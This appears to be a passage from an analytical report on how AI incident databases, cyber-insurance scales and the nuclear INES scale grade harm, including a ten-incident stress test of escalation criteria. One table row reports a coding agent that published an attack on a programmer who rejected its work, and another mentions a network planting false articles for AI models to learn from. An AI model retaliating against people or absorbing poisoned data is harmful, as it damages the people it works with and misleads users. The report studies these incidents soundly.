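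The amounts that separate the levels are called anchors. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* gives a full set. The research group based these anchors on work by CSET and by Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker's rating tool, and used them in a survey of experts.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
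| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

None of these anchors mentions AI. The bank's $40 million outage is at level 3 whether the agent or the clerk caused it, and the combined loss of $1.04 billion at 26 banks is at level 4. But the levels are wide. Each of the three middle levels for money covers a hundredfold range, and level 4 for physical harm runs from about 100 deaths to a million. There is also a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

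The tracker may not use exactly these anchors. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a June 2026 copy of the tracker's data, covering 1,498 incidents. Ten of them were at level 5 for direct financial loss. If that level began at $100 billion, those ten incidents would have cost at least $1 trillion in total, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker's top level starts lower or some of the scores are wrong.

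### Scores from a language model

Human annotators classify incidents slowly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents in the database had classifications under CSET's taxonomy by 2024. The tracker covers the whole database by using a language model to rate incidents.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method. The tool sent two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. The model first summarised the news reports and listed the harms in each category. It then rated the severity of those harms using only the structured list. Mylius withheld the news reports at this second stage because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. The model also wrote a short reason for each decision so that readers can see where a score came from. Arcola AI now runs the system.

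The June data has three scores per category, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. In the bank's case, the direct financial harm might be the bank's own loss, and the indirect harm might be the wages a shop could not pay that morning. Inferred harm is harm that the model derives from the description but that no report states.

In spot checks in 2025, Mylius found that the model's severity rating might differ from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20 per cent of incidents. Disagreement was more common in categories without numerical anchors. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now says that the model's ratings agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings agree with each other, but the article with the results has not yet been published.

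An error of one point is large on this scale. If the model rated the $40 million outage level 2, the record would imply a loss of at most $1 million. Matching human experts is also a modest standard if the experts disagree. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently because the available information is incomplete. A better model would not solve that problem, because it would read the same reports.

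### Adding up unlike harms

The levels are meant for comparisons within one category. "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories," Mylius writes. This warning is necessary because treating the categories as equivalent would value a death ten times higher at the bottom of level 4 than at the bottom of level 5. Level 4 starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Both rates are far below the US transport department's $14.2 million.

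Giving an incident a single score requires comparing the categories anyway. MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level whenever several types of harm were possible. This rule can put incidents in the wrong order. Suppose one incident kills 90 people and costs $90 million, while another costs $110 million and hurts nobody. The first is at level 3 in both categories and the second is at level 4. But if deaths are converted to dollars using the transport department's figure, the first incident's total harm is about $1.37 billion, more than 12 times the second's.

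Adding the levels together would be no better, because they only rank harms. The tracker's designers instead count the incidents that have moderate or high scores in several categories. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, that number almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Counting avoids arithmetic on the levels, but the result depends on how finely the designers divide harm into categories. A sexualised fake image of a child could already score under malicious content, rights and privacy, and the new category for child sexual abuse adds a fourth score even though the harm is the same.

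More elaborate statistics can mislead too. Giudici and colleagues treat the severity levels as ordinal and rank the harm categories by an index of how unevenly each category's incidents are spread across those levels. The index can be high even when nearly all incidents are at the lowest level. Environmental harm ranks first with an index of 0.461, but it would have been 0.462 if every incident had been Negligible. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* reports just one incident above Negligible for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer examination, though they caution that a high value doesn't by itself indicate severe harm.

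### Where the top level begins

The OECD uses terms instead of numbered levels. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines these terms as follows, in shortened form.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including a near miss |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
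| AI incident | An event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | An event that leads to a death, or to serious harm of the other kinds |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

The cause condition requires only that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead to the harm, directly or indirectly. The system needs no particular capability. The bank's outage is an AI incident because the OECD counts financial harm to organisations as harm to property. Each jurisdiction decides whether it is a serious incident.

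The definition of a disaster draws on those of the United Nations and the Red Cross and depends on who is affected. A power failure that a large country could easily manage might overwhelm a small island. The term accounts for local conditions, as earthquake intensity does, but it cannot be used to tell which of two disasters in different places did more damage.

CSET's earlier taxonomy rated overall severity on a single scale from Negligible to Critical, which the AI Incident Database still shows. An incident is Severe if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, and Critical if the number was large. The scale also counts people who were almost killed, so a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and one that narrowly misses can get the same rating.

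Severity scales used in AI incident databases can give very different ratings to the same event, such as the chemical plant accident in which an AI model opened the wrong valve and 60 people died.

| Scale | Rating of the 60 deaths |
|---|---|
| CSET's earlier scale | Probably Critical, the top level |
| OECD terms | Serious incident, or disaster if the community may be unable to cope |
| MIT FutureTech's anchors | Substantial, the third of five levels |

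A database that switched from CSET's earlier scale to MIT FutureTech's anchors would report far fewer incidents at the top level, even if the harm had not changed. If the threshold for the top level is low, 60 deaths and 60,000 get the same grade, but a threshold high enough to set the largest disasters apart will be reached by hardly any incidents. Databases could avoid much of this problem by publishing the number of deaths and the financial loss alongside the level, so that anyone could regrade the incident on another scale.

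MIT FutureTech set its top level high because the survey was about possible catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the survey, a Delphi study in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. For each of 24 risks, the 272 experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks.

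That finding depends heavily on which anchor the experts had in mind. At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths would equal $14.2 trillion, or 142 times the $100 billion that also counts as catastrophic. An expert who thought of financial losses was therefore judging a much smaller disaster than one who thought of deaths. The question also covered harm over five years and did not require it to come from a single event. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion of cyber damage a year, enough to pass $100 billion within two years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move some risks across the 10 per cent line.

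The survey's unit of harm doesn't refer to capabilities, but one of the 24 risks it lists as causes is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The experts gave this risk a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, with a confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tested the tracker's scale as a guide to action. They wanted a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. From 27 possible considerations they derived eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

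1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? If so, escalate.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has harm in any one category reached level 4 or 5? If so, escalate.
6. Does the spread of harm across borders call for international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
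8. Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, with a fault that other systems may share? If so, issue an alert.

The assessor discards an incident if AI was not a cause, if the system is out of scope, or if none of the later criteria applies.

This procedure handles the 26 banks better than the company frameworks and state laws do. A single outage is at level 3. But the agents share a model and failed on the same morning, so the assessor would combine the losses under the fourth criterion. The total of $1.04 billion is at level 4, which is enough to escalate. The assessor never needs to know what else the agent can do.

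The ten real incidents and their results were as follows.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
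| Chatbot users in many countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| A coding agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Behaviour that could do more harm at scale |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No evidence that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
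| OpenAI flagged a user's violent chats but did not alert police before the user carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm from linked incidents |
| A Russian network planted false articles for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm |

The procedure worked best for separate events in which investigators could trace what the AI had done, and less well for cases at the edges of its scope. Gomez and colleagues estimated the military case at level 5, the most severe of the ten, but discarded it. This is odd because their second criterion is that no domain should be excluded. They suggest that such a procedure might refer severe military cases elsewhere instead of dropping them.

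The scale itself failed on the Grok images and the psychological harm. Each is a cluster of many small events, and each scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any. Since the fifth criterion applies to one category at a time, no number of level 3 scores can add up to a level 4. Both clusters escalated only because the harm had crossed borders. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for harms of this kind.

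The scale also did not account for who was harmed. An outside investigation found that nearly 10 per cent of the Grok content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but the score would have been the same if all the victims had been adults. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the score when an incident affects children or other vulnerable people. The tracker has since gained categories for psychological harm and child sexual abuse. These categories put such harms on the scale but don't provide a rule for combining levels across categories.

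The scores also vary within the paper. In other passages, Gomez and colleagues rate the Grok images at level 4 to 5 in aggregate and the psychological harm at level 4, citing deaths and hospital admissions. Under MIT FutureTech's anchors, the deaths alone would stay at level 3 until they reached 100. If the same assessors can give the same harms different scores, the scale needs clearer rules for rating a cluster.

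### Triggers that fire before any harm

Under the third criterion, three kinds of event escalate at once, even if nobody has been hurt:

- a model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model leak or are stolen, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system

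Gomez and colleagues justify these triggers by three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. The theft of model weights, which California makes reportable only after an injury, can meet all three. The International Health Regulations set a precedent in public health by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, however mild.

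These triggers still depend on capabilities. The trigger for stolen weights does so explicitly, because it applies to a model "whose unmitigated capabilities pose a significant uplift in misuse risk", and somebody must have judged what the model can do. The weapons trigger depends on capabilities less directly. An investigator can read what the model told the attacker without testing the model, but still needs a standard for "expert-level" help.

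The loss-of-control trigger doesn't mention the system's abilities. Read literally, it would cover a simple chatbot whose developer had lost the password to its server. That wouldn't warrant an international response, so in practice an assessor would have to consider how much damage the system could do, which depends on its abilities and access.

For weapons, Gomez and colleagues accept the conclusion, writing that "capability-based escalation before harm is confirmed is justified". After an attack, it would be hard to establish how much AI had contributed, and police and intelligence services would hold the evidence. The comparison with smallpox is also limited, because health authorities know from long experience how deadly smallpox is, and naming the disease is shorthand for that past harm. Stolen model weights have no comparable record, so their severity has to be judged from an assessment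 of capability.

The test gives little evidence of how well the triggers would work, because none of the ten incidents escalated through them. The only case that did was a hypothetical version of the ricin plot in which AI had helped make the poison.

The near-miss criterion offers an early warning that relies less on capabilities. Security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database in under three minutes. It held about 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, some of which had permission to handle money. The company secured the database within hours, so the actual harm was only at level 2 to 3, but Gomez and colleagues estimated that it could have reached level 4 or 5. They based this estimate mainly on affordances and exposure, meaning what an intruder could have done with the tokens. However, the criterion applies only after an event reveals the danger, so it cannot rate a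 new system before anything has gone wrong.

### Harms without a starting date

Psychological harm from chatbots is difficult to treat as an incident. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found a severe potential for disempowerment, such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Neither figure measures how many people AI has harmed, because some of those ChatGPT users would have been ill anyway, and Anthropic measured potential harm rather than what happened to people afterwards.

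Hoffmann and Frase apply the usual causal condition, counting harm only if it would not have happened without the AI's behaviour. This is often impossible to know for one distressed user. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing rates instead, to see whether a pattern of interaction produces harm more often than expected from a baseline.

The harm also has no clear beginning or end. Because people use the same chatbots in many countries, the sixth criterion is met as soon as anyone identifies the problem, and it stays met. An assessor must then either escalate permanently, which adds no information, or ignore the harm and miss it getting worse. The MIT AI Incident Tracker leaves out diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The OECD's definitions cover a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but they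 don't specify when.

Time limits for grouping incidents create a similar difficulty. In the stress test, incidents had to occur within about 30 days to be grouped if they shared a technical cause, 60 days if people were using AI in similar ways, and 90 days if different models behaved alike. Investigators linked the incidents in the Russian campaign only months or years later, when these periods would have expired.

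Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy from finance. Banks lose money to fraud all the time, so an alarm for every fraud would be useless, and supervisors instead track losses against a baseline and act when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, developers and regulators would agree on categories of harm, continuously measure the rate of harm among users, and then decide how large a rise should trigger a report. Because the trigger would be based on the rate of harm, it would not require a capability threshold.

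None of the three steps is in place. OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories overlap but differ, and both companies published one-off studies rather than continuous measurements. Public databases hold too few incidents to establish a reliable baseline, and they depend on English-language news. The developers have far more data but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, the least incentive to report what it shows. Until there are common tolerances, each company in effect decides for itself what level of harm is normal.

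A tolerance also detects changes in the rate, not the amount of harm. If ChatGPT's rate stayed at 0.07 per cent while the number of users doubled, twice as many people would be affected without the tolerance being exceeded. A gradual rise can also go unnoticed if the baseline is updated each quarter. Growing at 5 per cent a quarter, the rate would reach about 0.126 per cent after three years without ever exceeding a tolerance of 10 per cent. Slow growth is a realistic concern, since Anthropic found that moderate and severe cases had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A fixed baseline would reveal the trend, but somebody would first have to decide that the rate in the chosen year was acceptable.

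## Insurance loss scales

The MIT tracker uses 13 categories of harm, and its designers warn against comparing levels between them. Insurers measure losses from fires, floods and broken legs in a single unit, money.

The clearest public scale of this kind comes from cyber insurance. The British insurance industry set up the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), an independent non-profit, to rate major cyber events in the UK. The CMC opened in February 2025 and gives each event a category from 0 to 5.

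### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's matrix

Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* explains that the category depends on the total financial loss and the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations. The CMC also expresses that number as a share of all UK organisations. A committee of outside experts reviews the estimates and places the event on a matrix, where the boundaries for financial loss are £100 million, £1 billion and £5 billion. The table shows the categories for four positions on the matrix.

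| Event | Loss | Organisations affected | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Synnovis, a blood-testing laboratory, 2024 | £100 million to £1 billion | Under 0.1 per cent | 2 |
| Attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op, 2025 | £270 million to £440 million | Two retailers and their suppliers | 2 |
| Attack on Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion | More than 5,000 | 3 |
| Top corner of the matrix | Over £5 billion | Over 136,000 | 5 |

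IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) gives the figures for the top corner. Accounts conflict on whether £100 million is the lower or upper limit of Category 1, the bottom of the scale.

Neither measure refers to what an attacker or a piece of software can do, and the event need not be an attack. In a trial run, the CMC gave Category 3 to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty security software update disabled Windows computers around the world. A mistake by an AI agent or a clerk could therefore count as a cyber event. According to Hayes, in *Will the new Cyber Monitoring Centre’s categorisation scale really help?*, the CMC rates only events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect several organisations. One bank's $40 million outage would be too small, but the combined outage at 26 banks could qualify.

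The scale does require a certain kind of cause, but the requirement concerns computers in general. If a flood had closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for as many weeks, the CMC would not have rated the event, even though the loss could have been identical.

The CMC's scale measures an event's effects, as the Mercalli scale does for earthquakes, and not its strength at the source. It is therefore slightly inexact to call it a Richter scale for cyberattacks, as journalists do, or to compare it with the five hurricane categories, as the CMC does. Forecasters can categorize a hurricane while it is still over the sea, but the CMC has to wait for the losses before it can categorize an event.

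### Two attacks on shops and one on a carmaker

The attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op became public in late April 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*, the CMC counted them as one event because the same group was probably responsible, the attacks came close together, and the methods were similar. The CMC left out an attack on Harrods at about the same time because too little was known about its cause and effects.

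These tests go further than California's law, which doesn't define "single incident". They would also work fairly well for the outages at the 26 banks, which happened on one morning and took the same form. For an accident, though, the committee would have to replace "same attacker" with something like "same model".

The estimate of £270 million to £440 million covers lost sales, the response to the attacks, repairs to computer systems, and legal and notification costs. Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts* reports that Marks & Spencer's online sales fell to almost nothing and its shop sales fell by 15 per cent. The CMC's method can include ransom payments, but this estimate excludes them because nobody outside the companies knew whether they had paid.

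The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) that August stopped the company's production lines for several weeks. The CMC's central estimate of the loss was £1.9 billion, mostly from lost output at JLR and its suppliers. The CMC called the attack the most damaging cyber event in British history. JLR, as a public company, could not comment, so a team of four to six people worked for more than a month from public data and conversations with suppliers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026).

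The estimate rested on large assumptions, including that the attack had not seriously affected the systems that run factory machinery and that production might not fully recover until January 2026. The team inferred the recovery date from how long JLR had taken to restart after the first Covid lockdown, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The category is much less likely to be wrong than the figure, because the loss would have to be more than 2.6 times the central estimate to pass £5 billion.

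Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* (March 2026) listed these as the two events the CMC had analysed in 2025. It also reported that an American counterpart should open in 2027. Criminals caused both events, and it is still unclear how the committee would handle a large loss caused by an AI agent's own mistake.

### What the totals leave out

The CMC excludes fines, legal liability, apology payments and any effects on individuals. It says these costs are rarely known in time for its target of publishing within 30 days, and that many of them are transfers, which move a loss from one party to another without adding to it. If a payment failure costs a shop £10,000 and the bank compensates the shop in full, counting both sums would give £20,000 for a £10,000 loss.

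In the running example, the CMC would therefore reach a different total from the bank's accountants. It would remove the compensation and penalties included in their $40 million, but add the losses of shops and employers whose payments did not arrive, as long as it could estimate them.

The exclusion of individuals is more serious. The Synnovis attack delayed operations and left London hospitals short of blood. *A Cyber-Richter Scale* (Muncaster, 2025) quotes a security director at Trend Micro who says at least two patients suffered long-term harm. Yet Synnovis got the same Category 2 rating as two attacks that mainly stopped people from shopping. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the committee, announced that rating and then said he would still describe the attack as one of the most impactful the UK had seen recently.

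Insurance loss scales capture privacy harms less well. In 2023, criminals used a flaw in the file-transfer service MOVEit to steal the personal data of around 64 million people. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* reports that the Centre's trial rating put the effect on the UK economy at about the lowest level on the scale.

Giving deaths a price would only partly fix this. The £1.9 billion cost of the JLR attack was then worth $2.55 billion, or about 180 deaths at the US transport department's value per death. An attack that killed 150 hospital patients and caused no other loss would still rank below the JLR attack, which stopped car production for several weeks. Some readers will accept that ranking because thousands of supply-chain workers faced losing their jobs, while others will conclude that deaths need a separate column.

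Insurers can reasonably reply that other measures mislead too. Martin points out that headlines tend to focus on the amount of data stolen, though disruption can do far more damage. His example is the 2021 attack on the Irish health service. Hospitals had to stop cancer surgery, but the service did not have to notify regulators until the attackers published some patients' records. A financial scale would have registered the disruption from the start, if only as the cost of cancelled operations.

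The UK government's own scale, used by its cyber security agency, the NCSC, instead has six levels based on who the victim is and how serious the threat to it is. The level determines which agency leads the response. An attack on an individual is in Category 6, the lowest, and the NCSC can assign a category on "preliminary indications". Such a scale can be used early, but it produces no loss figures for an insurer to add up. Its numbering also runs in the opposite direction to the CMC's, so a "Category 5" is a moderate incident on the NCSC scale and a catastrophe on the CMC's.

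### Why a contract needs a peril

Monetary losses can also trigger insurance payments. An *industry loss index* estimates the total a disaster has cost all the insurers in a market. Insurers buy their own insurance from *reinsurers*, and some of these contracts pay out based on the index instead of the buyer's own losses.

Suppose a reinsurer promises an insurer $50 million if any cyber event in 2027 costs the industry more than $2 billion. If the industry loss index reaches $2.3 billion, the reinsurer pays, usually provided the insurer has also lost some minimum amount. If the index reaches only $1.9 billion, the insurer gets nothing, even if the event has ruined it. This arrangement appeals to both sides because they don't have to argue over thousands of separate claims.

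A contract that specified only the sum would be unworkable. Without the words "cyber event", a $2 billion earthquake would also trigger the payment, and the reinsurer would have had to charge for earthquakes. Contracts therefore name a *peril*, the kind of event they cover, as well as a place, a period and a rule for deciding when several losses are one event. The peril serves as a cause condition, and naming a cyber event as the peril reintroduces a reference to technology.

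The CMC's ratings could serve as triggers, although they estimate losses to the whole economy, not just to insurers. A catastrophe that mostly hit uninsured companies would get a high CMC rating but barely raise an industry loss index. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, suggests using a category to decide when reinsurance or government support begins.

The CMC's founders wanted insurers to use its categories to define exclusions. Cyber insurers can afford frequent small losses but not one event that hits most of their customers at once, so they list scenarios they will not cover, such as war, the failure of critical infrastructure, or mass exploitation of a software flaw. James Burns of CFC, the insurer that proposed the centre, argued in The Insurer's *Clarity on systemic events will enable cyber reinsurance market to grow* (2023) that a policy could replace this list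 with one line excluding any event the CMC declares Category 5. Reinsurers could estimate how often that would happen, and policyholders could understand the exclusion.

The best insurance argument for a harm scale is that a limit on total loss applies however the loss comes about. An AI system might cause a catastrophe in a way that a list of scenarios doesn't include.

The customer bears the cost. The same £200,000 of damage to a small firm would be covered in a Category 4 event but not in a Category 5 one, and the firm might wait a month or more to learn the category. Muncaster quotes a broker who worries that the scale will lead to more exclusions but concedes that these might be better than the vaguer ones in use.

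### War, and harm to a state

The CMC grew out of a dispute over one such exclusion. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which many insurers do business. In 2022 it ordered its members to exclude at least those state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities.

Under this wording, the harm to a country must pass a threshold, which is not given as a number, and a state must be behind the attack. The threshold depends on what happens to the country, not on what the attackers' tools can do. Insurers could refuse the claims if a hostile government halted a country's payments for a week, but this exclusion would not apply if a faulty software update had the same effect.

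The second condition causes most of the problems. Hayes notes that linking an attack to a state can take months or years. In *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, Lewis (2025), one of the centre's founders, writes that smaller firms need the money within days or weeks. He also objects that the exclusion confuses war with *systemic* risk, the danger that one event harms much of the economy. A criminal gang could cause a systemic loss, and an attack by a state could affect only one company.

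### Exclusions for generative AI

Since January 2026, American liability insurers have also been able to exclude an entire technology, using optional forms that remove cover for harm connected with generative AI. The forms come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, which writes standard wording for insurers across the country. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the exclusion had reached that scale by September.

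One of the forms, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to product liability. It excludes bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code.

Suppose a ladder maker's chatbot gives a customer the wrong weight limit, and the ladder collapses and breaks the customer's leg. At a rival company, a human adviser makes the same mistake and it causes the same injury. If both companies have policies with this form, only the rival is insured. The two injuries would get the same score on any harm scale, but the cover depends on whether a chatbot or a person gave the advice.

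The definition therefore includes an ability, but not a dangerous one. The form does not distinguish between a chatbot on a ladder maker's website and the most capable model in the world. It is also unclear exactly what the definition covers. For example, a model that scores loan applications returns a number, and lawyers could argue over whether that is a "response".

Verisk singled out generative AI because several customers thought it posed unique risks, a vice president told The Insurer (2025). The Insurer could not find an existing definition that closely matched the one in the forms, though Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk as saying it drew on government sources and the association of American insurance regulators.

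"Arising out of" may cause more disputes than the definition. American courts often read the phrase broadly, requiring some causal connection but not a main cause. If a human adviser read the wrong limit from a manual that an AI had drafted and an editor had approved, the injury might still arise out of generative AI. Hoffmann and Frase's test, whether the harm would have happened without the AI's behaviour, would at least give the parties a specific question to resolve. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported in October that the chief executive of the broker Marsh had warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

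These forms would leave the bank largely unaffected, because it lost money without any injury or property damage. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, thinks cyber or property policies may cover business interruptions that involve AI. But many policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard.

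Other insurers offer *affirmative* cover, which explicitly includes AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured developers' promises about their models' performance since 2018. For example, a developer might guarantee that its model will catch 95 per cent of fraudulent payments. If the model catches only 88 per cent, the policy could fund the compensation the developer owes. A measured ability therefore defines the insured event, but the policy pays when the model performs below a set level, whereas OpenAI's safety thresholds apply when a model's abilities reach one.

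### Prices and shared failures

To set a price, an insurer needs the likely number of losses as well as their size. It can consult past claims for common cyber losses, such as a fraud against one company. Leiserson reports that insurers have grown confident about pricing these losses, but not about pricing systemic events, for which they have too few years of data.

Without a record of past losses, an insurer has to model how losses could happen. The insurer Beazley, which has published its scenarios for systemic cyber losses, adopted a method based on the paths an attack could take and reviewed how well security controls work. Researchers such as Anterola and colleagues take a similar approach to new models, building estimates from AI test results. Either way, the insurer has to consider what an attacker or a system can do. Even the CMC's experts consider capabilities when they look ahead.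 Martin told Computer Weekly that an attack by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has gained footholds in critical infrastructure, would be a Category 5. His forecast uses a harm scale but is based on the group's access and abilities.

The bank's insurer could start from the agent's permissions and the past cost of clerks' errors, but it would still need to know whether the agent makes mistakes more often than a clerk does.

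A widely used model creates a further difficulty because its failures may be *correlated*, meaning they tend to happen together. Suppose one insurer covers all 26 banks, and each bank has a 5 per cent chance each year of one $40 million outage. The calculation below compares independent outages with outages that all come from one flaw in a shared model.

| | Independent outages | One shared flaw |
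|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $52 million | $52 million |
| Chance that all 26 banks fail in a year | Practically zero | 5 per cent |
| Amount that losses stay within in 99 years out of 100 | $160 million | $1.04 billion |
| Chance of no outage in ten years | About 2 in a million | 60 per cent |

The average loss is the same in both columns, so an insurer that looked only at averages would charge the same premium. But with a shared flaw, the insurer would need access to six and a half times as much money to survive a bad year, and raising or borrowing that money is expensive.

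The last row shows how correlation affects loss history. If outages were independent, ten years of records would contain about 13, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. With a shared flaw, the insurer would more likely than not have seen none, and might conclude that the agent was safe. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times in that period, so even a clean record would be about software that the banks no longer used.

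Correlation also causes problems for estimates based on capability. If an insurer misjudges a model that all its customers use, it misprices every policy in the same direction, whereas misjudging one clerk affects only one policy. The insurer also has to find out which customers rely on which model, including those who unknowingly use it through another company's software.

Shared software is only one source of correlated losses. JLR's attackers broke into a single company, but the losses spread to thousands of its suppliers and dealers. An insurer that checked only which AI model each customer used would have missed those business ties.

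Insurers can respond by capping what they pay, excluding the largest events or passing the risk on. Leiserson favours a government reinsurance programme for cyber catastrophes, and governments already bear part of the liability for nuclear accidents. Such a programme would need a rule for when public money becomes available. That rule could use a category based on total loss, without naming any AI capability, but somebody would still have to estimate how often the government would pay.

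## The international scale for nuclear events

The Cyber Monitoring Centre rates an event by its losses, so it cannot rate one that caused no losses. The nuclear industry's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990, can rate such events. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened the experts who drew it up. More than 60 countries take part, and each rates its own events. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out the rules.

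INES has a simple condition on cause. It covers harm from radiation in civil activities, so it does not rate the death of a worker who falls at a nuclear plant. It also excludes deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation and the effects of medical treatment on patients. Investigators can measure radiation with instruments, but they have no comparable instrument for detecting an AI system's part in a loss.

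### Eight levels, three criteria

Level 0 is for events with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The designers wanted severity to increase about tenfold with each level. Raters check every event against up to three criteria and use the highest result.

One criterion is the effect on people and the environment. For smaller events, the level depends on the radiation dose and the number of people who received it. A dose of 20 millisieverts to one member of the public is Level 2. The same dose to 15 people is Level 3, because the rules add one level for ten or more people and two levels for a hundred or more. A single death from radiation is at least Level 4, and more than three deaths are at least Level 5.

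For large releases into the air, the level depends on the amount of radioactive material, measured in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second). Since some materials are much more dangerous than others, raters convert each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 terabecquerels of iodine-131, one of plutonium-239 as 10,000, and noble gases as practically zero.

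| Level | Name | Release, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | – |
| 2 | Incident | – |
| 3 | Serious incident | – |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 |

The IAEA based these levels on releases rather than doses because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low, which would make even a very serious accident look minor. As a result, the upper levels mostly describe the strength of the source, as earthquake magnitude does, and a Level 7 rating does not mean that many people will die of cancer. The lower levels mostly describe the effect on people.

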